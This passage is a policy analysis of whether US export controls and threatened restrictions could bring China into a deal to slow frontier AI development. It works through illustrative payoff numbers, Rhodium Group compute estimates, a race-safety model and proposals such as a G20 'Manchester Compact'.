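China has little reason to accept an agreement that leaves it behind for good. Starting from this problem, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States should be ready to threaten restrictions that would throttle Chinese AI development, and use the threat to get a deal under which both countries slow down.

An example shows how such a threat could work. Suppose the Chinese government values coming first at 100, tying with the United States at 60, coming second at 20 and a catastrophe at zero. If it races, it has a 30% chance of coming first, a 50% chance of coming second and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Tight trade restrictions would cut its chance of coming first to 5% and raise its chance of coming second to 75%. A deal would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%.

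| China's option | Average value to China |
|---|---|
| Race without new restrictions | 40 |
| Race under tight restrictions | 20 |
| Deal that keeps China second | 19 |
| Deal that lets China draw level | 57 |

With these invented numbers, China refuses permanent second place even under tight restrictions. But the threat of restrictions makes other compromises possible. China would rather race freely than accept a deal worth 30 to it, perhaps one that let the United States keep a small and shrinking lead, but it would take that deal over racing under restrictions.

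The threat works only if China expects the United States to drop it in return for a deal. Amodei's plan, by contrast, keeps the export controls in place during the talks. China would have less to gain from an agreement if it expected the controls to continue either way.

Goldstein and Salib aren't calling for a race; they had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that international collaboration was the rational American response to China's recent advances. But a threat could still fail, because Chinese officials might retaliate instead of negotiating, or conclude that the United States would never let them catch up whatever they signed.

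Beijing's response to Amodei suggests this distrust is a serious obstacle. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called his September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. His complaint has some merit, though it may partly be a bargaining position.

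Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round planned for November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The governments' accounts match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Such a channel doesn't slow anyone down, so it has no direct effect on L, but it might reduce k by helping the two governments contain an accident or avoid mistaking one for an attack.

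The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had also urged the two countries to discuss the speed of development in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Other experts doubt that China would keep a promise to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China has little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments. If that is right, a deal would need thorough checks. Inspectors could track chips and look for unusually large training runs, but they would need access to sites that both governments regard as vital to national security.

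On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, an advantage over an agreement among democracies. But the compact's four topics don't include a limit on the speed of development. The UAE, Malaysia and Singapore aren't G20 members, so the compact would also miss some of the most likely destinations for data centres unless other countries could join.

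A smaller coalition could do more if it included the Netherlands and Taiwan. Neither has a leading frontier AI developer, but they control machines and factories that every advanced chip depends on. Their support would make export controls much harder to evade. They would lose sales, though, and would probably expect something in return.

### Could export controls make the race worse?

Export controls are the main way to keep freed chips from reaching a rival, but they may also give that rival more reason to race. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two camps in Washington. Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls believe the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require a slowdown, they argue, the United States can slow down only if China does too. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang,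 and others reply that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how much compute the United States would have for each unit available to Chinese companies under two scenarios. In the first, the American government lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and chip sales.

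| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated renting | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These estimates allow a rough test of the objection. Even if strict controls were the only reason China's chip industry grew quickly, the United States would have about five times as much compute as China in 2030, the same as if it had allowed renting and Chinese production had grown slowly. But the controls would greatly widen the gap in 2027. If China's industry would have grown quickly anyway, the controls would also leave the United States further ahead in 2030.

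The United States could be in a weaker position after 2030, because a China with a strong chip industry of its own would have little to fear from American restrictions. The controls are therefore best suited to a slowdown in the next few years, and a government that planned one for the 2030s might already have used up its leverage. But easing the controls might not preserve that leverage either, because Rhodium Group expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy stays muddled.

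Controls that widen the gap in compute could still make the race more dangerous if they also increase enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, so controls raise safety only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. A lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If controls raise the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.5 if enmity increases to 0.6, but falls to 0.375 if enmity increases to 0.8. Rhodium Group's estimates cover the controls' effect on compute, but nobody has a comparable estimate of their effect on enmity.

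The controls may also make China's government more determined to speed up AI development, but they make the necessary compute harder to get. In a slowdown lasting a year or two, the chip shortage probably matters more, since China can't build a large chip industry that quickly, but over a decade the government's determination could matter more.

The United States could reduce the hostility without giving up the controls by stating what China would have to do to get them relaxed. For example, it might offer to license a set number of chips for hospitals and factories if inspectors could confirm that China had capped its research compute. Some of those chips could end up in AI research, but the offer would give China a reason to slow down, which open-ended controls do not.
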